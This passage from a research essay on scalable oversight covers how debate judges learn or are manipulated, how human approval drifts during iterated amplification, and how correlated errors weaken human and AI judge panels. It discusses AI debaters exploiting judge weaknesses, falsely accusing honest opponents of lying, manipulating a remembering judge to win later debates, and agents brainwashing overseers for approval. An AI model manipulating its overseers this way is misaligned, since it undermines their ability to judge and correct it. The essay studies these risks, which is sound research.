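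Wells, Kenton, Wang and their colleagues all froze their judges, so nothing a debater did in one debate could affect the judge in the next. The debaters and solvers learned to exploit weaknesses that the judges had from the beginning. This is a serious problem for debate, but it is not manipulation across debates. A judge with a memory might even resist some of these tactics, for example by learning to discount a critic that condemns everything.

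Exploiting a frozen judge can look much like changing the judge. When the solver in Kenton's experiments trained without a critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge had stayed the same and only the solutions it read had changed, but in a person this shift would suggest growing trust or fatigue. Researchers who see a human judge become more lenient during training will therefore need to find out whether the judge or the debaters changed, for instance by showing her some early debates again.

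None of the experiments described above directly tests whether debaters will manipulate a judge to win later debates. A direct test would need a judge who remembers earlier debates, a debater in training and an opponent that does not manipulate the judge for later debates. Researchers could reward some debaters for the whole series and others for one debate at a time, then repeat both versions with a judge who starts afresh each time. A debater that manipulates the judge for later debates would win less often early in the series and more often later, but only with the judge who remembers. If this pattern appeared only with rewards for the whole series, planning would be a plausible explanation. If it also appeared with rewards for single debates, selection would be more likely. Having a fresh judge decide the final debates again would show how many verdicts the manipulation had changed.

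## Do judges become more accurate as they watch more debates?

A judge who remembers earlier debates may be easier to manipulate, but she may also judge better than a beginner. If practice teaches people to notice weak evidence and evasive replies, a developer who replaces the judge after every debate loses that skill. Whether her memory helps depends on what she learns, and most of the material she learns from comes from the debaters.

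### Judging as a skill

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell compared judging debates with forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, found amateurs who forecast better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years and owed much of their success to particular methods, which improved with practice. Brief training in probability also made ordinary forecasters more accurate for one to two years. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

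Irving and Askell thought a judge's ability might matter a great deal because debate amplifies it. A strong judge can use the debaters' arguments to correct her own biases, while a weak judge rewards debaters for exploiting hers. Debate might then work only with judges above some threshold of ability. They called this an intuition, but if it is right and most people fall just below the threshold, a little training could be enough to make debate work.

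The comparison with forecasting is imperfect because forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, but debate judges often won't. Irving and Askell suggested starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. The judge's skill then has to carry over to harder questions in other fields. They considered this transfer essential for trusting debate, but did not know whether it would happen.

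On the less hopeful view, a judge mainly learns the habits of the debaters she has seen. To use invented figures, suppose that in her first 50 debates, the side that quotes more sources is right 90% of the time. She starts at 75% accuracy, learns to pick that side, and reaches 90%. Dishonest debaters then learn to quote just as many sources, so the number of sources no longer indicates who is right. If she still relies on it alone, her accuracy drops to 50%. Anyone who measured only the first 50 debates would conclude that she was becoming a better judge.

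### People who judged many debates

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the most thorough attempt to help judges improve. The researchers recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from a university debate team, who both debated and judged. Each question was about a science fiction story that the debaters could read but the judge could not. The debaters argued for different answers and could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was right half the time. The group completed 413 sessions over about six months, roughly 22 per judge.

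Judges saw the correct answer after every session, competed on a leaderboard and discussed their mistakes in group meetings. If practice with feedback improves judging, their accuracy should have risen with experience, but Michael and colleagues did not report accuracy by experience. Overall, judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a human adviser. All the consultancies and all the sessions with AI debaters took place later in the project, and the group's membership changed along the way, so these averages don't separate the effect of experience from the effect of session type.

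The researchers' data are more informative about selecting judges. The two best judges judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them, though some of that may be luck. According to the researchers' statistical model, a judge one standard deviation above average would be right in about 90% of human debates, and a judge one standard deviation below in about 79%. Choosing good judges would therefore improve accuracy, but only moderately.

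The errors in these sessions suggest that some lessons would last longer than others. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind, which gave the other side no chance to reply. A judge who learns to wait for the reply will benefit whoever the debaters are. Other lessons depended on the debaters. In the group meetings, people advised each other to distrust AI systems that offered few quotations, because the systems were bad at making a false answer look good. They also recommended asking the AI to summarize the whole story, since the summary might give away the right answer. These tricks worked on GPT-4 in 2023, but training a debater to win would remove the weaknesses they relied on.

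Judges also learned on their own to vote firmly against any debater caught in an obvious lie. The rule is sensible, but in some sessions the dishonest debater won by persuading the judge that the honest one had lied. Debaters who know what a judge has learned to punish can accuse each other of it.

Feedback did not eliminate judges' overconfidence. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. They may have started out worse and improved, but the published figures combine early and late sessions.

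Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories with AI debaters, but gave judges no feedback after their initial training, to reduce the effects of learning. The researchers trained 30 people and kept 21, based on how well the trainees agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. This is close to the filter that Irving and Askell wanted, because it does not require knowing the right answers, although it could favour people who share the same mistakes. The judges then worked through seven batches of questions while the researchers adjusted the experiment. In the final test, each judge got 47 questions over four weeks.

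These judges were right in 88% of debates in the final test, after averaging about 110 judgments each in earlier batches. Across all the experiments with fixed transcripts and GPT-4 debaters, accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. Differences in accuracy between these experiments can't be attributed to practice alone, because the questions, the debaters' instructions and the length of the arguments kept changing. The smaller batches had only about 150 to 170 judgments each, so an improvement of a few percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

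The judges also had little left to learn. Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a judge chose wrongly and found that the honest debater had used the evidence poorly in 67% of them and the judge had been inattentive in 25%. Since judges were wrong in 12% of debates, perfect attention would have raised their accuracy by about three percentage points at most. When the researchers later tested weaker AI debaters, judges were less accurate than in any of the GPT-4 experiments, despite about two months of practice. The questions were also new, but practice evidently did not make up for poor arguments.

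Neither research team asked a judge about the same story twice, because the judge might remember facts from the first debate. Judges could still carry over habits, suspicions and beliefs about how debaters behave. Michael and colleagues point out that keeping judges ignorant is harder outside fiction, because people become familiar with a subject as they judge more questions about it.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) has this problem because all 121 of its claims were about COVID-19. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who each judged an average of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies. Before each session, the judge said whether she thought the claim was true. Accuracy rose from 63.2% before debates to 70.1% after them, and fell from 61.4% before consultancies to 60.0% after them. Mainstream and sceptical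 judges both gained about seven points from debate. Judges were overconfident after both kinds of session, but less so after debates.

The answers judges give before reading a debate could help show what they learned from earlier ones. If a debate about masks teaches a judge something general about the virus, her initial answers on later claims should be more accurate. If she has only learned to evaluate arguments, her initial answers should be no more accurate than before, but the debates should help her more. The main results of Rahman and colleagues combine all sessions, so they cannot separate these two kinds of learning or show that either took place.

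### One debate per person

Some researchers avoid the problem by having each person judge only once. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* to keep one debate from affecting how a person judged the next. They divided 507 participants among five conditions. The topics were ten technologies that many people know little about. About half the participants in each condition began with a false belief, for example that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft. Participants answered a more specific question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again.

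In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which was statistically significant. Among people who dealt with a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is encouraging, but part of it could come from doubt instead of knowledge. If a debate made people so unsure that they guessed, their accuracy would rise from 41% to 50%.

The design has clear advantages. Every verdict comes from a judge unaffected by earlier debates in the experiment, which is close to the theorems' assumption of a new judge from a stable pool. The verdicts are also statistically independent, as long as the judges don't confer. With repeat judges, researchers have to account for many verdicts coming from the same few people. When Michael and colleagues did so, the difference between debate and consultancy only just remained significant.

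But an experiment like this measures only beginners. It estimates the verdicts that people give in their starting states, J(q, s₀), and doesn't measure how a debate changes the state. A developer who employs the same judges for months needs to know how they judge in later states, when they might be more accurate than beginners or might have learned to trust the wrong debaters.

One might hope to compare experiments that used different numbers of sessions.

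| | Sessions per judge | Accuracy without the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | about 45 in the final test, after many others | 60% | 88% |
| Michael and colleagues | about 22 | about 50% | 84% |
| Rahman and colleagues | about 9 debates and 7 consultancies | 63% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 1 | 41% | 58% |

Experienced judges seem to do better in the last column, but more likely because the tasks differed than because experience helped. In the first two experiments, judges had no reason to favour either answer and could rely on genuine quotations. In the other two, many judges began with mistaken beliefs. The gains also do not increase with experience, since people who judged a single debate improved by 16 points and those who judged about nine improved by seven. Only an experiment that follows the same judges over time can show whether experience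 makes them more accurate.

Carro and colleagues did test a limited form of carry-over in another condition, where people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For instance, after a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, they might be asked whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the questions before the debate and 58.4% on the related questions afterwards, which was not significantly better than chance.

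The researchers conclude that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because people did about as well on those as others did on the question debated. However, the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so the result is compatible with full transfer or none. The percentages imply that 89 people took part in this condition, but reliably distinguishing 58% accuracy from guessing would take about 275. Even a clear result would have shown only that people remember facts about a topic, not that they become better judges.

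### Resistance and trust

Experience could also change how people respond to persuasive tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems debate who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's arguments to use a rhetorical technique, such as technical jargon, logical fallacies or unnecessary length. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate after a practice round with immediate feedback.

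The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so a typical attempt at manipulation may have less effect. But debate training also selects for what persuades judges, so this filter may make the test more realistic.

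This experiment can't show whether the effect would last. After 20 debates with feedback, a judge might learn to ignore the jargon. She might also overreact and distrust technical language from honest debaters, who sometimes need it. Without feedback, she might get used to jargon and stop noticing it. These outcomes would affect debate very differently, and a shift of 8.6 points in a person's first debate is compatible with all of them.

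Trust can build up in a similar way, and Recchia and colleagues (2026) give an idea of its effects in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*. They created trust in advance by telling people that an AI system was usually but not always correct, then asked them to evaluate its answers. In one of their two studies, people became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the system was wrong, but gave no advantage overall.

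Repeat judges could come to believe, without being told, that a system is usually right, and this belief might be harder to change because they would have seen the evidence themselves. But they would also have had chances to see the system fail, so their trust may affect their judgments differently than trust based on an instruction would.

### How to test whether judges learn

A good experiment would have the same people judge debates for several weeks and would control what they could learn from them. Researchers could assign judges at random to one of three histories:

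- In the honest history, frank concessions and careful quotations usually come from the debater with the right answer.
- In the dishonest history, debaters behave this way while they are right, to earn the judge's trust, and then use the same manner to defend false answers.
- In the control group, people spend the same amount of time on unrelated reading tasks.

Feedback should also vary, with some judges learning the right answer immediately, some a month later and some never. Immediate feedback is best for teaching, but delayed feedback is closer to real supervision, where people may take months to discover a mistake. Errors can also compound during a delay, because a judge who accepts a false answer and isn't corrected will count that debate as another reason to trust the debater who won it.

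At the end, everyone would judge the same new debates on unfamiliar subjects. The honest side would have the frank, careful manner in half of these debates, and the dishonest side would have it in the other half. If judges from the honest history improved only when the honest side had that manner, they would have learned to recognise a style. If they improved in both halves, and by more than the control group, that would be evidence of a general skill. Researchers should also report accuracy for true and false claims separately, because a judge who has merely become more lenient will accept more of both. Testing the judges again some months later would show whether the skill lasts, as it did for the forecasters.

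The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones with repeat judges. Suppose beginners are right 75% of the time, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 80%. They would need about 1,100 independent verdicts per group. If judges differ in skill as much as Michael and colleagues estimated, that means about 90 people per group, each judging 20 test debates. Testing every combination of three histories and three kinds of feedback would take roughly 800 people, so a first experiment might compare only the honest and dishonest histories, with delayed feedback for both.

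## What happens to iterated amplification when human approval drifts?

In iterated amplification, the person who trains an AI system also gets help from it. Her answers shape the next version of the system, and that version's replies may change what she believes or approves of before she trains its successor. The main argument for the scheme's safety assumes that she stays the same throughout.

### The training loop

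In Christiano and colleagues' loop, the human (H), a model that imitates the human (H′) and the assistant (X) all work at the same time. Whenever H answers a question Q with X's help, the system stores a transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A) containing Q, the *k* subquestions, X's replies and H's final answer. H′ learns from these transcripts and answers many more questions in H's place, and X learns from those answers in the distillation step. Each answer stays in the training data for about ten uses before a newer one replaces it.

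Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification, because the model learns to copy the assisted human. Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications X would instead be trained to maximise a reward learned from the assisted human's judgments. The human's approval would then determine what X tries to achieve.

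The program that played H in the 2018 experiments followed fixed rules, so its standards could not drift. The tasks were measuring distances in a network, applying a reshuffling of 64 items many times, working out a variable from a series of definitions, finding the root of a tree, and adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern. Each task needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

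Errors still built up a little, even with a perfectly steady H. X was always less accurate than the team it was copying. The team, in turn, was slightly less accurate on harder questions than X was on the easier questions those depended on, because one wrong reply from X could spoil the team's answer.

### The inductive argument

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, Christiano defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what people want it to do. Write P(X, H) for "X is trying to do what H wants". The safety argument starts with a model for which this is true, then claims that each round preserves it:

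P(Xₜ, H) ⇒ P(Amplify^H(Xₜ), H) ⇒ P(Xₜ₊₁, H).

The first arrow means that a well-meaning person with well-meaning assistants forms a well-meaning team. The second means that distillation copies the team without adding new aims. If both hold in every round, the final model is aligned with H.

The same H appears in every term. If Hₜ is the person in round *t*, the round ends with P(Xₜ₊₁, Hₜ), a model aligned with the person who trained it. The next round has to start from P(Xₜ₊₁, Hₜ₊₁), which neither arrow establishes. The argument would work if we also assumed that a model aligned with the person in one round is aligned with the slightly different person in the next. But it would then show only that the last model is aligned with the last person, and the original person, H₀, might still reject that model.

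### Two illustrations

The figures in both examples are invented. Suppose that, at the start, the person training a system wants it to present a statement as fact only if it is at least 95% sure the statement is true, and the system follows this rule exactly. A small bias in distillation then leaves the system's threshold 0.2 percentage points below hers in every round. The table shows the thresholds after 20 rounds.

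| The person | Her threshold | The system's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her original standard | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| Lowers her standard by 0.3 points every round | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| Treats the system's current threshold as normal and accepts 0.3 points less | 85.2% | 85.0% |

In the last row, distillation has contributed 4 points and the person's drift another 6. A statement that only just qualifies is now three times as likely to be false as it was at the start. The distillation errors add up only because she gets used to them. A person who keeps her standard corrects the error in every round, so it never exceeds 0.2 points. She can correct departures from a standard she sets herself, but not factual mistakes she doesn't notice. In all three rows, comparing the system with the person currently training it shows a gap of only 0.2 points.

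In the second example, distillation is perfect, but each change in the person depends on the one before. In the first round she lowers her threshold from 95% to 91%. The less cautious system answers more questions, which makes caution seem less valuable to her, so she lowers the threshold again, by 80% as much as last time. The changes add up to

4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 points,

and her threshold settles at 75%. By round 15 it is moving by less than 0.2 points per round, so the training looks stable. At the start she would have called anything below 90% reckless, but no single change was larger than 4 points.

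The size of the first change is little help in predicting where her threshold will settle. It would settle at 87% if each change were half as large as the one before, but at 55% if each were 90% as large.

### Can the system correct the drift?

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) gives a reason for optimism about gradual drift. A corrigible system helps people correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control of it. Even if it has only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences, it can predict that she would want that idea to become more accurate. Christiano therefore expects small errors to shrink over time, as long as the system starts out close enough to what she wants. He argues that this also protects amplification. The combined system's values may drift as it becomes more capable, but it will keep trying to correct the drift unless the drift is large enough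 to destroy its corrigibility.

This is a good answer to distillation error. In the first example, a corrigible system would notice that its threshold was 0.2 points too low and raise it, but only to the overseer's current threshold. If she has moved from 95% to 85%, the system will help her apply the 85% standard more exactly.

A corrigible system might still slow the overseer's drift by telling her about it. If she wants to know when its replies are changing her standards, it should warn her. This works only while she still wants the warnings. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* points out that Christiano's approach depends on people having a notion of corrigibility that amplification preserves. That notion can drift too, for instance if she comes to see the warnings as a nuisance.

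### Approval now or approval on reflection

Christiano's *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the reference website Arbital, describes an agent that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The agent's designers have to decide which version of the overseer gives the rating.

One option is to rely on the overseer's judgment from before the action. *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026), which draws on work by Abram Demski, explains that an agent that wants a high rating afterwards might brainwash the overseer to get it, whereas one that consults her present judgment will reject this plan because she disapproves of being brainwashed.

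However, the overseer's approval can drift without the agent planning it. In each round the agent can do only what the current overseer approves of, which stops it from deliberately working toward a different overseer. But its replies can still change her a little, and the next round consults the changed overseer.

The 2026 post gives other reasons for scepticism about amplification. An agent may have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, which requires a learned substitute for the overseer, and the post raises the question of what happens when the substitute's judgments differ from the real person's. If the person's judgment drifts, the two will differ even if the substitute was perfect when it was trained. The designers will then have to choose between the person's old judgment and the new one.

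Another option is to ask what the overseer would approve of after reflection. She might then notice that her threshold had fallen and want it back at 95%. But very long reflection could change her priorities, so Christiano preferred to ask what she would say after a few hours in ordinary conditions. In *Abstract approval-direction*, also on Arbital, he adds that people have to do the reflecting if a system is to learn from examples of it. In practice, they might spend a week doing this with existing AI systems. The assistants that may have shifted the overseer's standards would then be helping her reconsider them. Christiano also lists the concern that just looking at actions optimised for her approval could distort her judgment.

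In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano wants the overseer to become wiser and better informed, and he writes that her values are stable even though she is not. This is weaker than assuming a fixed human because it lets her beliefs change, but it still assumes that working with the system won't change her values.

The overseer and the user may also be different people. Suppose an engineer oversees the training of a system for a company's customers. If what she approves of drifts, the product changes for all of them, including those whose own standards have stayed the same.

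### What research on repeated training has found

Most experiments on repeated preference training simulate the people. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model a system that trains on those of its own outputs that users select, while the users come to like what the system produces:

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β)wₜ + βφₜ₊₁.

Here w stands for the users' preferences, φ for the average features of the system's outputs, and β for how quickly the users adapt. If all the training data come from the users' selections, the process has many resting points, and its starting point determines which one it reaches. At each resting point, the system produces a single kind of output and the users have come to prefer exactly that kind. If trainers mix in enough fixed reference data in every round, the process has only one resting point and reaches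 it from any start.

In the main experiment, an image generator went through 20 rounds. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When they initially preferred cats, cats became the most common type instead. When 90% of the training images came from a fixed set of real photographs, all ten types of image remained about equally common.

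Drift was not the main cause of the takeover. The simulated preferences moved only 1% of the way per round, and mostly towards images that the users already liked. Selecting repeatedly for one fixed preference would have had much the same effect. The theorem about reference data also sets a much stricter condition than the experiment needed. At the experiment's settings, it guarantees a single resting point only if selected images make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data, but 10% caused no trouble in practice. In another test, selected images made up 67% of the data, and Wei and colleagues still kept four types of image above a target of 8% each by choosing the reference images carefully.

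*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) considers repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round, a reward model learns people's preferences and is then used to train the AI system, which affects the outputs that the next reward model learns from. The paper concludes that existing theory does not guarantee steady progress towards a stable reward model, meaning one that retraining would leave unchanged.

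*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) offers a more hopeful result: retraining can settle on factors that don't depend on the model, even if they are weak compared with the model's own influence. Suppose, using invented figures, that the person's threshold in each round is a weighted average, with 90% of the weight on the system's current threshold and 10% on the one that outside evidence supports. The gap between the system and the evidence then shrinks by 10% per round, so about 12% of it remains after 20 rounds. In the example where the threshold settled at 75%, there was no outside evidence to pull it back. Amplification should therefore be safer for questions like whether a program runs than for questions like how much risk is acceptable.

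*Value Drifts* (2025) found that three methods of preference training on two popular datasets barely changed the positions on contested topics that language models had acquired earlier in training. This suggests that preference training need not add much drift of its own. But the datasets were fixed, so the result can't show what happens when the people supplying the preferences change.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants to make 60 choices per session about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to repeated questions 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the question, and more often on difficult ones. The researchers also trained a simple model on each person's choices in each session, and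 each person's models disagreed somewhat more the further apart the sessions were.

For the 153 people who were unsteady on both measures, predictions were wrong 16 percentage points more often than for the steadiest group. Models trained on one of their sessions also tended to get worse at predicting later choices. A predictor like H′ would face the same difficulty. No AI assistant advised these participants, and the study lasted at most two weeks, so it shows how much people's answers change without the influence amplification would add.

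### Fresh labels, stored labels and several models of the human

Trainers have to choose how long to keep the human's transcripts. If H′ learns only from recent ones, it will drift with her. Training it on old ones as well will keep it closer to her original standards, much as the real photographs stabilised the image generator.

The earliest transcripts show how the person coped with X's useless first replies, so they contain little evidence of what she would have done with the excellent replies X gives later. Trainers could get more relevant reference data by showing X's latest replies to people who have never worked with the system. These people would not be the original person, but the assistants would not have influenced them.

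A single H′ trained on everyone's transcripts from every round blends the judgments of different people at different times. If half the transcripts reflect a 95% threshold and half an 85% threshold, H′ might apply a threshold of about 90%, which nobody chose. With a separate model for each person and period, trainers could give every model the same question and see such differences. In the kidney study, a language model trained on everyone's choices predicted individuals less accurately than models trained on one person each. The models also differed in design and in their share of the training data, so pooling may not explain the whole difference.

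Training a separate model for each person and period would take more data. If trainers divided the 24,000 calls from the largest of the 2018 tasks among ten people and ten periods, each model would have only 240 examples, and Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls than theirs.

Trainers could also try to keep people's approval from drifting. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested ways to bring people's choices closer to the rule that the learning algorithm assumes they follow, including training them to follow it. Retraining people regularly in this way might hold a threshold at 95%, but the designers would then be choosing the standard. Alternatively, the system could follow people's changing preferences. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) covers a common method of training models on people's choices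 between responses. It notes that static versions of the method often fail to capture changing preferences and leaves the problem to future research.

### When drift is learning

Some changes in approval are improvements. Suppose the person set her threshold at 95% because she thought a false statement did 19 times as much harm as a true one did good, so a statement was worth making only if the system was more than 95% sure of it. After 20 rounds she learns that people usually correct false statements quickly, so the harm is only nine times the benefit. The right threshold is now 90%, and a system that kept using 95% would preserve her mistake. A threshold of 75% would be right only if the harm were three times the benefit.

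Her threshold alone does not show whether she has learned something about the harm or just stopped caring about it. Keswani and colleagues had this difficulty with real choices, when about half of their participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients over time. If the participants were tired, a system should learn from their earlier choices, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should learn from the later ones. The researchers concluded that telling these explanations apart requires people's reasons as well as their choices.

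The person's satisfaction at the end is not good evidence either. Christiano told Filan that a society that had gone down a bad path would by then be happy with where it was. The person who settled at 75% would be satisfied too. Her original self is a useful check, but she knew less and may have been too cautious. A fairer test would give her original self the evidence that came up during training, without the assistants' recommendations, and ask whether it justifies the change. This is impossible once she has changed, but trainers could ask her before the first round what evidence would persuade her to accept 90%, and later check whether it had appeared.

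## What if the same people answer many subquestions?

Having too few workers can cause problems even if their standards never drift. HCH gives every node of its tree to a fresh copy of the human, but a company that fills 10,000 nodes with a staff of 20 will use each person about 500 times. Reusing people this way creates two problems with different causes.

Shared error means that people make the same mistake for the same reason, such as a common misconception. It doesn't require memory. It is extreme in ideal HCH, because every copy of Hugh starts with the same false beliefs. Leakage requires memory, because it happens when a worker carries information or a conclusion from one node into another that should have been independent. Hiring people who have never worked on the tree would prevent leakage, but the newcomers might all share the misconception.

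### Combining unreliable copies

Splitting up a task lets errors accumulate, since a single failure can ruin the result. To counter this, Christiano proposed reliability amplification in 2016, which combines several copies of an agent that usually works into one that fails less often.

Christiano considered a severe kind of failure, in which the agent has a small probability ε of working against the people it should help and otherwise means well. The method draws three agents, which talk to each other and each propose an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the method picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

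If ε is 1%, two or more of the three agents are bad only about 0.03% of the time. Exactly one is bad about 3% of the time, and choosing a proposal at random would then select the bad agent's a third of the time, which brings the failure rate back to 1%. The method helps only if the two good agents can recognise good proposals better than chance. If they always can, the failure rate falls to 0.03%.

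Agents may find it hard to choose a good answer by voting when a question has many good answers. If 99 answers are good, one is bad and the agents can't tell which, voting doesn't help them avoid the bad one. A bad agent that is much cleverer than the others might also persuade them. Tasks with several steps add another difficulty, because an agent may choose its first move as part of a plan that only it knows. If another agent wins the next vote, the plan is lost, so the agents have to agree on a plan that any of them could continue.

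The calculation also assumes that the three agents fail independently. Suppose that one failure in ten comes from a question on which every copy fails. Three copies then reduce the failure rate from 1% to about 0.12%, and a task that uses ten such trios fails about 1.2% of the time. This is worse than the single worker's 1%, so each cycle would make the system less reliable. If failures were fully independent, the task would fail about 0.3% of the time, and each cycle would make the system more reliable. Adding more copies to each group would not help much, because the shared failures alone come to about 1% over ten questions.

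### What correlated answers are worth

The formula that limited the repeated questions in the 2023 debate protocol comes from survey sampling, where it gives the effective sample size. If *n* answers have errors with an average correlation of *r*, the variance of their mean is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. They are therefore worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent answers. With 100 answers and a correlation of 0.1, that is 100/10.9, or about 9.

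A correlation of 0.1 between two workers' errors is easy to overlook. If each worker is wrong on 10% of questions, that correlation means both will be wrong on 1.9% of questions, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

The effective sample size describes how precise an average is. It does not give the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how the errors are distributed. For that, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a beta-binomial model, in which each question has its own level of difficulty. If workers are wrong with average probability *m*, the probability for a particular question comes from the distribution

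Beta(ms, (1 − m)s), where s = 1/r − 1.

A higher correlation means that errors concentrate on fewer, harder questions. When Yang and colleagues took repeated votes from the same AI judge, this model typically predicted the majority's accuracy to within one percentage point, whereas predictions that assumed independence were off by eight or nine points.

The table applies the model to a tree of 20 nodes that must all be right. Each worker is right 90% of the time, so with one answer per node the whole tree is right only 12% of the time.

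| Correlation between answers to the same question | One node right, majority of 5 | All 20 right, majority of 5 | All 20 right, unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 84% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 97.1% | 55% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 91.6% | 17% | 20% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 12% | 12% |

At a correlation of 0.5, collecting five answers per node instead of one gains five percentage points, and collecting a million would gain about three more.

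These figures assume that errors at different nodes are unrelated. If the same few people answer every node, their errors will tend to occur together, which can help a tree of this kind. In the extreme case where all 20 nodes are right or wrong together, the tree is right 90% of the time. But a tree that relies on checks does much worse when errors occur together. If one worker is wrong 10% of the time and a second worker misses 10% of those errors, 1% of answers are wrong and go unnoticed. If half of the first worker's errors come from a belief the second shares, and the second misses all of that half, the figure rises to 5.5%.

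### How similar are people's errors?

A small group of writers can influence a whole dataset. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets of questions and sentences that crowdworkers had written to train and test language models. A few people had written most of each dataset, and one person had written 24% of the examples in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

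Geva and colleagues found that telling a model who had written each example raised its accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%. The gains on the other two collections they tested were under two points, and one of them could be due to chance. Models could also often recognise the most productive writers from the text alone. When models were tested on OpenBookQA questions by people whose work they had not seen, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split. To check whether the new writers' questions were just harder, the researchers took the most productive writers in turn, removed each one's examples from the training data and then put a small share back. Accuracy on the rest of that person's questions rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the three collections, so difficulty was not the main reason. It hardly changed in the third collection, which was by far the largest.

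The language models of 2019 were much weaker than today's, but the warning applies to H′, the model that imitates the human in iterated amplification. Workers also write the subquestions in its training transcripts. If the same 20 people wrote them all, H′ may learn their habits, and testing it on more of their transcripts would not reveal this. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test examples.

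More recent data allow a rough estimate of how often people's errors coincide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used three datasets in which 100 people had labelled each item, for instance by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When a label counted as an error if it differed from the majority, ten people's labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 between people's errors, close to the 0.1 in the example above. The estimate draws labels from a pool without tracking who gave them, so it does not measure whether a particular person repeats the same mistake across items.

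Training may not remove shared errors. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that even trained judges are swayed by the first number they hear, treat past events as more predictable than they were, and make mistakes in statistical reasoning. If most people share these biases, recruiting more people will not cancel the biases out.

### Juries of AI models

Researchers have measured shared error more thoroughly in AI judges, because a model can answer thousands of questions cheaply. Kohli's panel had nine models from seven families. On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. A panel of nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step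 by step made their errors more alike.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, found much the same with small models that checked answers against a reference solution. They tried all ten possible three-member juries from their five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the errors of better judges were less independent on one of its two main tests. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding weaker models to a larger group of leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, less than the original three's 93.3%. So a few good judges can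 be more accurate than many poor ones, even if the poor judges' errors are independent.

The difference between asking one judge repeatedly and asking several judges is clearer in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops. Its 21 judges included some models more than once, with different instructions. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family contributed more than adding a new set of instructions. Unlike Kohli's panel, the *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members.

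| Who votes | Votes | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
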